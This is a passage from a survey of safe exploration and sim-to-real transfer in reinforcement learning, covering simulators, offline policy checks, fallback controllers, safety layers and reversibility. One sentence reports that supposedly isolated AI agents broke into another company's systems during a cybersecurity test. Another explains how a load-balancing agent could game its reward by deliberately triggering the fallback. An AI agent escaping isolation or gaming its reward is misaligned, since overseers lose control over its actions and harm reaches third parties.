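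Wagenmaker and colleagues instead use the simulator to train a set of exploration policies that together reach as many different situations as possible. One of them will press A 19 times, since the simulator correctly predicts where that leads. The agent runs these policies on the real lock, adds some random actions, finds the prize, and learns its final policy from the real data. Reaching a useful situation usually takes less precision than completing the task, so exploration policies can still work despite simulator errors that would make a policy trained to complete the task fail.

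They tested this on a robot arm that had to push a puck from the centre of a table to the edge. Policies trained in the simulator, even with randomised friction, failed on the real arm. When the researchers fine-tuned the finished policy on the real arm, it failed in all six runs. With data from 15 exploration policies, the arm learned the task in all six. In a simulated hammering task, fine-tuning improved the finished policy, but more slowly and to a much lower success rate than learning with exploration policies.

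Their theorem states when the method is certain to help. The simulator's error has to satisfy:

*δ* ≤ *λ* / (64*dHA*³)

*A* is the number of actions, and *d* is the number of features in a mathematical description of the dynamics. *λ* measures how well policies in the simulator can reach the least accessible of these features. If the condition holds, the agent can get arbitrarily close to the best real policy, and the number of real trials grows polynomially with the length of the task. If the agent instead uses a finished policy and random actions, that number can grow exponentially.

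The condition is very strict. Because *λ* can't exceed 1, *δ* must be below 1/(512*H*) even with two actions. By the simulation lemma, a finished policy would then lose less than 0.2% of the highest possible reward anyway. That would be good enough for most purposes, though the loss can still matter in a very long task that gives a single point of reward at the end. The theorem's number of real trials also grows with the sixteenth power of *H*. The main practical support for the method therefore comes from the robot experiments, where the simulator was much too inaccurate for a finished policy to work.

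The method also assumes that the simulator and the real system have the same states, actions and rewards. It has no cost limit, so policies trained to reach every kind of situation will reach the dangerous ones too. That may be acceptable with a puck on a table, but not on a system with users.

### Simulated websites for language-model agents

Language-model agents that use websites especially need simulators. A real site is slow, it changes from day to day, and an agent that deletes an item often can't restore it. Writing a conventional simulator for every site would take a huge amount of work.

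*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model as the simulator. The system, DreamGym, gives this model the task, the agent's latest action, the history so far and some similar past examples. The model reasons about what the action would do, then writes a description of the next page. It also gives a reward of 1 if the agent has completed the task. The same model creates new tasks by varying difficult ones that the agent can sometimes complete.

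DreamGym replaced different shares of real experience in different experiments:

- In one set, the agents trained entirely on simulated pages and matched agents that had trained in the real environments with standard algorithms. No new real interaction took place, although the simulator itself had learned from recordings of real sessions.
- In another, the agents trained in DreamGym first and then in the real environment. They did over 40% better than agents trained only in the real environment, and used less than 10% as much real data.

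Chen and colleagues argue that the simulated pages don't have to be perfectly realistic as long as they are varied, informative and consistent about cause and effect. Yang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for Balsa, whose crude simulator covered many plans. But DreamGym's simulator also determines whether an attempt counts as a success. If it wrongly accepts an order that a real shop would reject, the agent will learn to place such orders, and more training in DreamGym will reinforce the habit. Real trials at the end can correct this if someone has made them safe to run.

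### Testing a policy before it runs

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 looks for evidence that a transferred policy is safe. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* points out that earlier guarantees held only if the dynamics relevant to safety were the same in both environments, and therefore trains the agent to tolerate differences in them. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) pairs each controller with a region of states in which statistical tests support its safety. In experiments with a drone and a pole balanced on a cart, controllers needed a large region to work on real hardware.

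*Agentic RSR* (2026) transfers written notes to a real robot along with the policy. The notes record which actions worked, which failed and why. They leave out the simulated positions of objects, so the agent must locate them again before it acts. A separate check blocks movements outside a safe workspace.

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) test a new policy without running it. Their method, Dejavu, requires a safe policy already in service and uses its logs to estimate the new policy's cost. Suppose the old policy takes a risky action 10% of the time and the new one would take it 20% of the time. Dejavu then counts each logged risky action twice and each safe action 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, times. If the risky action costs 1 point and the safe one costs nothing, the old policy's average cost is 0.1. The weighted average is 0.1 × 2 =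 0.2, which is the new policy's average cost.

For a longer task, Dejavu multiplies the weights of all the steps. It then calculates an upper limit on the new policy's expected cost, and the policy goes into service only if that limit is within the budget. The calculation stays valid however often the operator repeats it, so the operator can check after every batch of logs and stop as soon as the policy passes.

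A system that keeps learning will test many policies, so Tangri and Calliess fix the total chance of error in advance and divide it among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than one. In their experiments, they allowed 7.5% for all future tests and another 2.5% for the chance that the first policy was unsafe.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator's quality. A bad simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more logs to pass it, which causes delays but doesn't put an unsafe policy into service. This is a major advantage over the simulation lemma, whose guarantee weakens as the simulator gets worse.

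Long tasks are still a problem. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten logged actions, that log has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a few such logs can dominate the estimate. Dejavu works best when each new policy stays close to the last, and it can't assess actions that the old policy never takes. It also assumes that the real dynamics don't change and that runs are independent. Its budget, like most, limits only the average cost.

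Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks in which a second simulator stood in for the real system. The policies it deployed stayed within the safety guarantee and earned more reward than those from *SPiDR*, which also stayed safe but needed its penalty tuned for each environment. An agent that learned directly in the "real" environment earned the most, but its policies often broke the cost limit. Dejavu used up to 10 million steps of "real" experience on two benchmarks and up to 1 million on the third. All of this data came from policies already deployed, so the tests added no new risk. However, few physical robots could supply that much data.

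## Limiting what is tried on the live system

Dejavu decides whether a whole policy may go into service. But an agent that keeps learning on a live system also has to try individual actions whose results it can't predict well, and any of them could overload a server or damage a machine. A designer can let the agent explore only actions it already predicts to be good, let a simpler controller take over, correct each action just before it takes effect, or allow only actions inside a region that earlier trials have shown to be safe. Each method needs some prior knowledge and can fail when that knowledge is wrong.

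### Exploring among actions already predicted to be good

Balsa builds its plans with a *beam search*, which keeps the 20 most promising ways of joining some of the query's tables and extends the best of them until it has ten complete plans. After training, Balsa runs the plan with the lowest predicted latency. During training, it first excludes any plans it has run before, unless it has already run all ten.

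Suppose the top three plans have predicted latencies of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3 seconds, and Balsa has already run the first two. It then runs the third. The 0.3-second difference between the first and third may be just prediction error, so the trial probably adds little delay and might find a faster plan. The rule relies on the value network to separate good plans from terrible ones, but not to rank the good ones correctly. Yang and colleagues call this *count-based exploration*, because the agent favours actions it has taken less often.

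They compared it with two alternatives. Some agents didn't explore and always ran the plan with the lowest predicted latency. Others explored at random. At occasional points in the search, they discarded all candidates but one and continued from there, which put random joins into the plans of about 10% of the training queries. This is milder than running completely random plans, which had often timed out in early experiments.

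By the end of training, Balsa's plans for the training queries were about 8% faster than those of the agents without exploration and 14% faster than those of the agents with random joins, so random exploration was worse than none. On new queries, Balsa did much better than both. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of different plans it had tried. But the agents with random joins had tried about as many, and their results were less stable, so variety alone is not enough. One bad join early in a plan can slow the whole query, however well the network plans the rest.

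The weakness of this method is that it never tries a plan outside the top ten. If hash joins and nested loops work about equally well, one agent may come to use mostly hash joins and another mostly nested loops. Exploration then adds only new plans that resemble the ones the agent already tends to choose. A single agent tried about 27,000 different plans for 113 queries, or about 240 per query, although an average query in this benchmark has billions of possible plans. Eight agents trained separately tried 197,000 different plans between them, so their plans hardly overlapped.

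Yang and colleagues pooled the records of the eight agents and trained a new agent on them, without running any more queries. They tested it on 24 queries whose join patterns did not occur in the training set. An ordinary Balsa agent failed to beat PostgreSQL on these. The new agent matched PostgreSQL immediately, and after 50 more rounds on the training queries it was 20% faster. This method needed eight times as many trials as training a single agent.

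Restricting the choice to the top ten plans also offers little protection when the predictions are poor. An untrained network ranks plans arbitrarily, so the untried plan it ranks highest could easily be terrible. Balsa relies on the simulator to get past this stage and on timeouts to stop the bad plans that remain. Because the network predicts only latency, a fast plan that fills the server's memory could still be in the top ten.

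### Handing control to a fallback policy

A fallback policy protects the system even when the agent's predictions are wrong. In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) called this idea "training wheels" and tested it on a *load balancer*, a program that distributes incoming requests among servers. Marcus and Papaemmanouil had earlier used the phrase for learning from cost estimates.

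For each request, the agent chooses one of ten servers and one of seven waiting times. If the server hasn't answered within that time, the load balancer sends a copy of the request to another server. Copies help when the servers are mostly idle, because the user gets whichever answer comes first. But when the servers are busy, copies lengthen the queues, which delays more requests and produces more copies. A few bad choices can therefore leave a backlog that later good choices can't clear.

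The safety condition requires every queue to hold fewer than 100 requests. Once a queue reaches that limit, the fallback policy takes over and sends each request to the server with the shortest queue, without making copies. It stays in control until all the queues are empty. The fallback policy is not especially fast, but it will eventually clear the queues as long as requests arrive more slowly than the servers can process them.

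The agent tries to minimise the sum, over all its decisions, of:

(*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) × (*M*ᵢ + *βF*ᵢ)

Here *t*ᵢ is the time of decision *i* and *M*ᵢ is the number of unfinished requests, including copies. *F*ᵢ is 1 while the fallback policy is in control and 0 otherwise, and *β* is a penalty, which Mao and colleagues set to 500.

Without the penalty, the agent could learn to trigger the fallback policy. Suppose an untrained agent leaves 300 requests unfinished on average and the fallback policy leaves 50. If *β* is zero, the agent can raise its reward from −300 to −50 per unit of time by quickly filling one queue past the limit. Mao and colleagues warn that a neural network can get stuck doing this and never learn to balance the load itself. With *β* at 500, the reward per unit of time is −550 under the fallback policy and −300 under the agent's control, so even an untrained agent does better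 by keeping control.

In the main experiment, the share of small requests rose, then requests began to arrive twice as often, and finally the servers swapped speeds, all without warning. After each change, the agent's old policy soon broke the limit, the fallback policy cleared the queues, and the agent gradually learned a new policy. The longest queue stayed below 300 requests and response times stayed below 100 milliseconds, with rare exceptions early in training. Without the fallback policy, the queues began to grow without bound within the first 1% of the experiment.

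The learned policies also had response times 9.8% lower than those of the best fixed rule on the first workload and 11.5% lower on the third. However, all ten servers were simulated, so this was not a test on a live system. The queues also grew well past 100 waiting requests, so the limit worked as a trigger and not as a cap. An operator who can't tolerate more than 100 would need to set the trigger lower.

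The system also has to detect when the workload has changed. If the agent breaks the limit repeatedly after a long quiet period, the system makes the agent's choices more random and then slowly reduces the randomness again. Mao and colleagues wrote this rule by hand and doubt that it would suit other applications.

They also prove that, in any decision problem, forbidding some states leaves the best policy unchanged if that policy never enters them. Forbidding a state here means that entering it brings an infinite penalty and the agent can never leave. The best policy never incurs this penalty, so it receives the same reward as before, while every other policy receives the same or less.

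The condition is much stronger than it looks, because "never" means with probability zero. In the experiment, requests arrive at random, so a large enough burst can push a queue past 100 under any policy. Every policy therefore has an infinite expected cost, and the theorem gives no way to choose the best one.

The best choice can also lie beyond the limit when there is no burst. The simulated servers process between 0.15 and 1.05 requests per unit of time. If all requests are the same size, a server at the top of this range clears a queue of 105 in 100 units, while one at the bottom takes 133 units to clear a queue of 20. A new request should therefore join the longer queue, but the fallback policy would already have taken over and would send it to the shorter one.

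The real design also has a finite penalty and gives control back to the agent. The theorem covers neither, so the evidence that the agent still learns a good policy comes from the experiment.

The method fails where no safe fallback exists. Mao and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example, and even stopping can be dangerous on a busy road. Load balancing suits the method because the effects of a bad choice fade as the queues clear, which would not happen if the agent had deleted a record. Even in load balancing, the queues will keep growing under the fallback policy if requests arrive faster than all ten servers together can process them.

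### Correcting each action before it takes effect

A fallback policy replaces the agent's action entirely, even when a small change would have made it safe. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) instead adds a *safety layer* that changes each action only as much as needed to make it safe. This works for continuous actions, such as the force of each motor in a robot. A query planner can't slightly adjust a choice between two joins, but it could use a trained classifier to rule out unsafe ones.

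The layer needs a forecast of every quantity that has a limit, such as the temperature in a data centre. Dalal and colleagues use a forecast that is linear in the action:

*c*′ ≈ *c* + *g* · *a*

Here *c* is the quantity's current value, *c*′ is its value after the action, and *a* is the action, written as a list of numbers. The list *g* gives the effect of each part of the action on the quantity. A small neural network calculates *g* from the current state.

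If the policy proposes an action *μ* and the limit is *C*, the layer calculates:

*λ* = max(0, (*c* + *g* · *μ* − *C*) / (*g* · *g*))

*a*\* = *μ* − *λg*

The system then carries out *a*\*. If the forecast is within the limit, *λ* is zero and the action stays as it was.

Suppose a room is at 24 degrees, the limit is 25, and the action sets two machines' workloads. If *g* is (2, 1) and the policy proposes (1, 1), the forecast is 24 + 2 + 1 = 27 degrees, which is 2 degrees over the limit. The layer divides 2 by *g* · *g* = 5 to get *λ* = 0.4 and changes the action to (0.2, 0.6), which brings the forecast to exactly 25 degrees. It reduces the first machine's workload more because that machine heats the room more per unit of workload.

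This formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. With several limits, the layer calculates *λ* for each and corrects only for the largest. In a cooling system, lowering the temperature may raise the pressure, so if the temperature needs the larger correction, the layer can push the pressure over its limit. Dalal and colleagues suggest treating several limits as one, for example by tracking only the distance to the nearest wall, but they tested this only briefly.

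The layer also predicts only one step ahead. A heavy vehicle approaching a wall at speed may still be at a safe distance after the next step but no longer able to brake in time. Dalal and colleagues allow for this by starting the corrections early. In one of their tasks, a spaceship flies along a corridor one unit wide, and the layer keeps it at least 0.05 units from each wall. A faster ship would need a wider margin, but the formula doesn't give its width.

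The layer was tested on four simulated tasks, in which the agent moved a ball or a spaceship without touching the walls. In ten training runs of each task, agents with the layer never broke a limit in the test episodes that followed each training episode. Agents that received a penalty near the walls still hit them in a large share of episodes, however wide the penalty zone was. The layer also sped up learning. In the spaceship tasks, only agents with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing before they could earn any reward.

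This is strong evidence for these four tasks, but it doesn't guarantee the same result on others. The layer depends on accurate forecasts, which it learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Each episode ended when the ball or ship broke a limit, which is harmless only in a simulator. Dalal and colleagues expect operators of real equipment to use existing logs and to have a cautious controller that steps in before a limit is reached.

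The variety of these data mattered more than the accuracy of the forecasts. When the agent repeated a single random action throughout each episode, the network's forecasts became more accurate, but the layer protected the agent less.

### Expanding a region shown to be safe

The methods so far use knowledge that exists before the agent starts. Another approach begins with a few actions known to be safe and uses each trial to find out which similar actions are also safe.

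*SafeOpt*, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) present in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, looks for the best setting of a system when every trial must score above a safety threshold. Their applications include electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting could harm a patient. The method uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried setting from the scores of similar ones and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. In a common version of the method, the algorithm may try a setting *x* only if:

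*μ*(*x*) − *βσ*(*x*) ≥ *h*

Here *μ*(*x*) is the predicted score, *σ*(*x*) is its standard deviation, *h* is the safety threshold, and *β* sets the margin for error. Suppose *h* is 10 and *β* is 2. A setting close to earlier trials has a predicted score of 13 and a standard deviation of 1. Its pessimistic score is 11, so the algorithm may try it. A setting further away has a predicted score of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 2. Its pessimistic score is 8.5, so the algorithm may not try it yet. If a trial of the first setting reduces the second setting's standard deviation to 1 and leaves its predicted score unchanged, the second setting's pessimistic score rises to 10.5 and the algorithm may try it next.

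Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt finds the best setting it can reach in this way. If a better setting lies beyond an unsafe region, SafeOpt will never reach it.

The guarantee depends on choosing *β* correctly. The proofs calculate *β* from an upper bound on the function's *RKHS norm*, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that nobody can currently derive such a bound from realistic prior knowledge. If the bound is too low, the algorithm can easily try unsafe settings. If it is far too high, the algorithm treats every untried setting as unsafe and stops exploring. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms that rely on this bound are safe in practice.

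Researchers have proposed two ways to avoid making the user guess the norm. The LosBO algorithm instead needs limits on the measurement noise and on how steeply the score can change. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that these limits are also unknown, and that the steepness is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Its own algorithm estimates the norm from the data and comes with a proof of safety. But no finite set of trials can rule out a sharp drop between the points tried without some further assumption about the function, so the guarantee still depends on what the user assumes.

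#### When one action leads to the next

SafeOpt judges each setting separately. In most reinforcement learning tasks, an action also has to leave the agent in a state from which it can continue safely. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, describe this with two objects. The *uncertain model* lists, for every state and action, all the next states that are still possible given what the agent knows. The *feasible zone* is a set of states paired with actions that meets two conditions:

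- Every state in the zone is within the safety limits.
- Whichever of the possible next states follows an action in the zone, that state also has an action in the zone.

The agent may take an action only if the zone includes that action in the current state. The second condition then guarantees that the agent will always have another permitted action. A robot rolling towards a wall too fast to stop is already outside the zone, even though it has not yet broken a limit.

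Trials inside the zone improve the model by shortening its lists of possible next states, and shorter lists allow a larger zone for new trials. Yang, Zheng and Li's algorithm alternates between updating the zone and the model until neither changes. They call this point the *equilibrium* and define it as the goal of safe exploration. The zone at the equilibrium can be smaller than the truly safe region, because the model still includes some possible dangers that no safe trial can rule out.

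All the trials take place inside the zone, so the zone can grow only if they also reveal something about actions outside it. This requires assuming that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Here, the results of two trials may differ by at most *L* times the distance between them. The designer has to choose *L*, and if it is lower than the true value, the model may rule out results that can happen.

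The algorithm is very sensitive to setting *L* too high. In one simulated task, the agent pushes an object along a line and has to keep its position and speed within limits. The true value of *L* is 1.73.

| *L* chosen by the designer | Rounds until exploration stopped | Share of the largest safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |

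Overestimating *L* by 10% only slows the agent down, but overestimating it by 16% leaves it with about 1% of the safe zone. The change is probably this sudden because positions and speeds are whole numbers in this task. Two states can be 1, 1.41 or 2 units apart but nothing in between, so raising *L* to 2 abruptly allows many more next states. Even so, *L* is hard to choose without knowing its true value. Yang, Zheng and Li suggest starting high and lowering *L* until exploration works, without going below the true value, which they propose estimating from existing data.

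The agent also needs a good initial model. In the same task, this model was exactly right for a small area around the resting point. Without that area, the agent found only 0.04% of the zone. The algorithm never broke a limit in the experiments, but it found only 52% of the zone for a pendulum with the standard settings, compared with 96% for a simple vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle. These were all small simulated tasks. Computing time can grow with the cube of the number of state-action combinations, so larger tasks would need approximations.

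#### Starting from a cautious policy

Operators often have something more useful than a few safe actions, namely a whole policy that is safe but slow. Wendl and colleagues call this a *policy prior*, and it can come from a simulator or from old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the learning agent take an action *a* in state *s* at step *t* only if:

cost so far + *γ*ᵗ × *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *d*

Here *d* is the safety budget for the episode and *γ* is the discount factor. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is a pessimistic estimate of all future costs if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and the cautious policy chooses every action after that. It includes a penalty for each step at which the agent's model of the system is uncertain. If the condition fails, the cautious policy takes over.

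Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has used 10, and discounting is negligible. An action with an expected future cost of 8 and a surcharge of 5 brings the total to 23, so the agent may take it. With a surcharge of 9, the total would be 27 and the cautious policy would take over. More trials reduce the model's uncertainty, which lowers the surcharge, and the agent may then be able to take the same action.

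SOOPER hands over to the safe policy before the budget runs out, whereas the load balancer's fallback policy took over only after a queue had broken the limit. SOOPER also doesn't need a tuned penalty, like the load balancer's 500, to discourage the agent from seeking the fallback. The agent practises in its own learned model of the system, where handover ends the episode and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the safe policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore benefits from handing over only when it can't do better itself.

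Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates are wide enough. It also assumes a known bound on an RKHS norm, so the criticism of SafeOpt applies too. The working version replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. Like *SPiDR*, it can't detect errors that all its models share.

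Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on, and it stayed within the budget on all of them. They also trained it on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the motors and the position measurements made the car hard to control. The agent kept to the budget in all five training runs and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy. But the budget, like Dejavu's, limits only the average cost, and the method assumes that someone can put the car back at the start after each episode.

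### A trial on a real engine

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* (Bedei, Koch and colleagues, 2025) combines a measured safe region with corrections to each action. The agent controlled a single-cylinder research engine that ignites its fuel by compression, without a spark. This kind of combustion is efficient and clean but hard to control, because hot gas left over from one cycle affects the next. A single bad action can severely damage the engine. The agent set the valve timing and the amounts of petrol and ethanol for every cycle, about 12 times a second.

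Nobody knew the safe limits, so a separate program measured them first. It started from a safe setting and moved outwards step by step in fixed directions. Whenever the cylinder pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired, it recorded the distance as a limit and turned back. It averaged repeated measurements, because the same setting can be safe in one cycle and unsafe in the next, and it kept separate limits for different combustion conditions. This took 68,000 cycles, about an hour and a half of running time. The program could find the limits only by crossing them, so the method depends on small violations being harmless.

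During learning, a safety monitor checked every action against these measurements. It looked up the limits in the nearest measured directions and calculated how far from the safe setting the action could go:

*R* = 0.15 + *w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + …

*R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the measured limits, on a scale where each control's range ends at 1. The weights *w* add up to one and are larger for directions that are closer or that the program measured more often. The extra 0.15 lets the agent make small mistakes and learn from them. If the two nearest limits are 0.6 and 0.8 with equal weights, *R* is 0.85. The monitor would then pull an action at a distance of 1.2 straight back to 0.85. The agent also received a penalty that grew with the correction.

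At first, the monitor replaced most of the agent's actions. In one group of similar cycles, the share it replaced fell from 88.5% after 2,000 training cycles to 53.2% after 12,500 and 12.9% after 27,000. Learning the policy took about 50,000 engine cycles, fewer than measuring the limits had taken, and lasted about two hours including pauses.

Bedei and colleagues compared the result with a neural-network controller trained on the 68,000 measured cycles.

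| | Learning agent | Reference controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles over the pressure limit | 19 | 330 |
| Average excess, in bar per degree of crankshaft rotation | 0.61 | 1.18 |
| Typical error in engine load, in bar | 0.137 | 0.107 |
| Thermal efficiency | 30.2% | 28.8% |

The agent broke the pressure limit far less often than the reference controller, but the comparison favours the agent because the reference controller had no way to take the limit into account. The agent was slightly worse at the main task of producing the requested load. The monitor did not prevent every violation during training, partly because of the 0.15 allowance and partly because combustion varies from cycle to cycle.

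In a second experiment, the agent had to get half of the engine's energy from ethanol. This took it into a region that the program had not measured, so the researchers switched the monitor off. They relied on the agent's existing safe policy and reduced the random variation in its actions. Over 120,000 cycles, the agent came close to the ethanol target, and the number of violations in a test run fell from 159 to 4. (The starting policy was the one that had broken the limit only 19 times in the earlier test, so the counts from the two tests are not comparable.)

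This was a single successful run, and nothing would have stopped the agent if it had chosen a dangerous action. Bedei and colleagues describe the long measurements as the main limitation of their method. They would like the monitor to learn its limits while the agent trains, but then the same action could have different results from day to day, which would make the agent's task harder to learn.

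## Trials that change the system: copies, resets and isolation

The race car that learned with SOOPER could practise because someone put it back at the start after each episode. The research engine could exceed its limits because a misfire did no lasting damage. An action is *reversible* if the system can return to its earlier state without unacceptable harm or expense. If it can't, a timeout may come too late, and how much it still helps depends on what the trial has already changed.

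### What stopping a trial undoes

If a query that only reads data reaches a limit of 60 seconds, the database can stop it and has nothing to undo.

A *write transaction* is a group of changes that the database must make completely or not at all. While it runs, it holds locks on the rows it has changed. If the agent's trial has changed five million rows when it reaches the 60-second limit, the database has to roll it back by restoring every row. In a database that overwrites rows and keeps the old values in a log, this can take as long as the changes did, and the locks remain until it finishes. Other users then wait two minutes instead of one, and if 50 requests per second need those rows, 6,000 can be waiting by the end. PostgreSQL keeps old versions of rows beside the new ones, so it can abandon a transaction almost immediately, but the discarded versions take up disk space until a clean-up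 process removes them.

Rollback undoes only the transaction in progress. A *migration*, which moves a database to a new structure, often runs as many separate transactions. If the time limit expires after 400 of 1,000 batches, the database undoes the current batch and leaves the data 40% converted. Programs written for either structure may fail until someone finishes the migration or writes another to reverse it.

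A rollback can't undo an action outside the system's control, such as an email to a customer. The agent can send a correction, but the original stays in the customer's inbox. A timeout can make matters worse, because an agent that gets no reply from the mail server can't tell whether the message went out, and if it tries again the customer may get two. A deleted file can also be impossible to restore unless someone kept a backup.

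### Running trials on a copy

A *snapshot* is a copy of a database's contents at one moment, and trials on it can't change the original. Tao and colleagues require one for BayesQO, even though its plans only read data, because bad plans can produce very large intermediate results that would disrupt the database's other work. A snapshot prevents this disruption only if it runs on its own hardware. LimeQO can use a snapshot or wait until the database is idle. Waiting saves the cost of a second machine, but a trial may still be running when users return.

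Working on a copy also changes which trials are worth making. Suppose one search runs ten plans that take 5 seconds each, and another runs nine plans that take 60 seconds each and one that takes 1 second. With users waiting, the first search is better because it takes 50 seconds in total rather than 541. On a copy, only the best plan matters, and the second search's best plan saves 4 seconds every time the query runs, which makes up for the extra 491 seconds of searching after 123 runs. Tao and colleagues therefore call reinforcement learning the wrong tool for offline search, because it is designed to keep the total latency of all trials low and so avoids risky plans that might be informative.

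The calculation works only for queries that repeat, but many do. Tao and colleagues report that 60% of the queries in the median database on Amazon's Redshift service are exact repeats, and that some queries run hundreds of times a day.

### Testing plans before users meet them

BayesQO and LimeQO give users a new plan only after it has beaten the default plan offline. Tao and colleagues report that most real deployments of learned query planning, including those at Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, work the same way. When a user's query arrives, the system uses a stored plan if it has one and otherwise calls the ordinary planner, so no machine learning runs while the query is being handled.

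*Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, which works this way and is on by default for production jobs on SCOPE, Microsoft's system for large data-processing jobs. *AutoSteer* (Anneser, Tatbul and colleagues, 2023) reports improvements of up to 40% over the planner of the database engine PrestoDB, and its tests included a production workload from Meta. Both systems search narrowly. According to Yi and colleagues, QO-Advisor tests only plans produced by changing a single planner rule, and AutoSteer tests a fixed number of the most promising plans.

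Yi and colleagues argue that verification of this kind guarantees that no query gets slower, as long as the data don't shift. To defend this assumption, they report that LimeQO needs only a few hours to find most of the improvement, so the data have little time to change, and that the best setting for a query usually stays the same even when the data do change. The guarantee also depends on a plan taking about as long in service as it did in the test. A new query always gets the default plan the first time.

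Random variation can still lead the operator to accept a poor plan. Suppose 48 alternative plans all average 10 seconds, like the default, but individual runs vary with a standard deviation of half a second. If the operator times each plan once, the fastest run will take about 8.9 seconds, and a plan no better than the default will look 11% faster. Timing the fastest plan again before storing it would expose most such errors.

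### What a copy leaves out

A plan can pass its test on an idle copy and fail under load. Suppose it needs 4 GB of memory and takes 2 seconds on a copy with 64 GB. If 20 users run the query at once on an identical live server, the plans together need 80 GB, and the database has to move some of the work to disk, which is much slower. A copy also has no other users holding locks, and its data become more out of date every hour.

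An agent can't test writes on a read-only snapshot. It can test them on a writable copy, but the operator has to restore the copy after each trial so that the next one starts from the same state. If restoring takes ten minutes and a trial takes ten seconds, the agent spends 98% of its time waiting.

The copy also has to be cut off from everything the agent must not touch. An agent that practises on a copied shop database will send real emails if the copy can still reach the live mail server. Isolation has failed in practice. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test of the agents.

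### Learning to return to the start

A robot's workbench can't be restored from a saved snapshot, so a person usually puts everything back between attempts. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) has the agent learn to do this itself. The agent learns two policies and alternates between them. The *forward policy* attempts the task, and the *reset policy* is rewarded for returning everything to the starting state.

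The reset policy also decides how far the forward policy may go. Before the forward policy takes action *a* in state *s*, the agent checks that:

*Q*ᵣₑₛₑₜ(*s*, *a*) > *Q*ₘᵢₙ

The left-hand side is the reset policy's expected reward if it takes over after the action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this is the probability of a successful reset. With a threshold of 0.4, a robot may push a puck to a spot where it has a 70% chance of retrieving it, but not to the edge of the table, where the chance is 10%. If the action fails the check, the reset policy takes over immediately. As this policy improves, more actions pass, so the agent can explore further.

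The agent asks for a manual reset only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times. In a small grid with squares that the agent could not leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps it needed to solve the task. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a puck, the agent needed half as many manual resets as one that started every episode afresh. It learned somewhat more slowly but reached the same reward. A simulated robot that ran along a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended with a much higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

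Practice from the starting state matters even when nothing can go wrong. In a task of catching a ball in a cup, an agent with no resets kept the ball in the cup after catching it, since that earned the maximum reward. It never learned to catch the ball from below the cup.

This reset policy begins untrained, unlike the fallback policies on the load balancer and the race car, which were safe from the start. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a danger until that danger, or a similar one, has led to a manual reset. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass. All the experiments were simulated, and a real robot would have to work out from noisy sensors whether it had returned to the start.

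The method does not suit tasks that are irreversible by nature, because it assumes that the agent can get back from at least one of the states with the highest reward. In a grid with two equally good goals, the reset policy kept the agent away from the goal it could not leave. But sending an invoice cannot be undone, so an agent that must be able to reverse its actions will never send one.

### Why enough exploration finds a trap

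Having to meet a danger once is acceptable if someone can put the robot back on its feet. A *trap* is a set of states that the agent can never leave, so one visit is too many. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every environment will eventually meet one. Their agent has a single life without resets and earns between 0 and 1 point per step. The argument has five steps:

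1. The agent is *asymptotically optimal* in every environment that a computer could simulate. In each of them, the reward it can expect from its current position gets ever closer to the best that any policy could achieve from there.
2. The real environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to almost maximal reward forever.
3. It follows that the agent tries everything. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, the agent will respond to it with every computable course of action, infinitely often.
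4. Some situation that keeps recurring offers a course of action that destroys the agent with probability at least *ε*.
5. The agent therefore takes that course again and again. Its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero.

If *ε* is 1%, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%.

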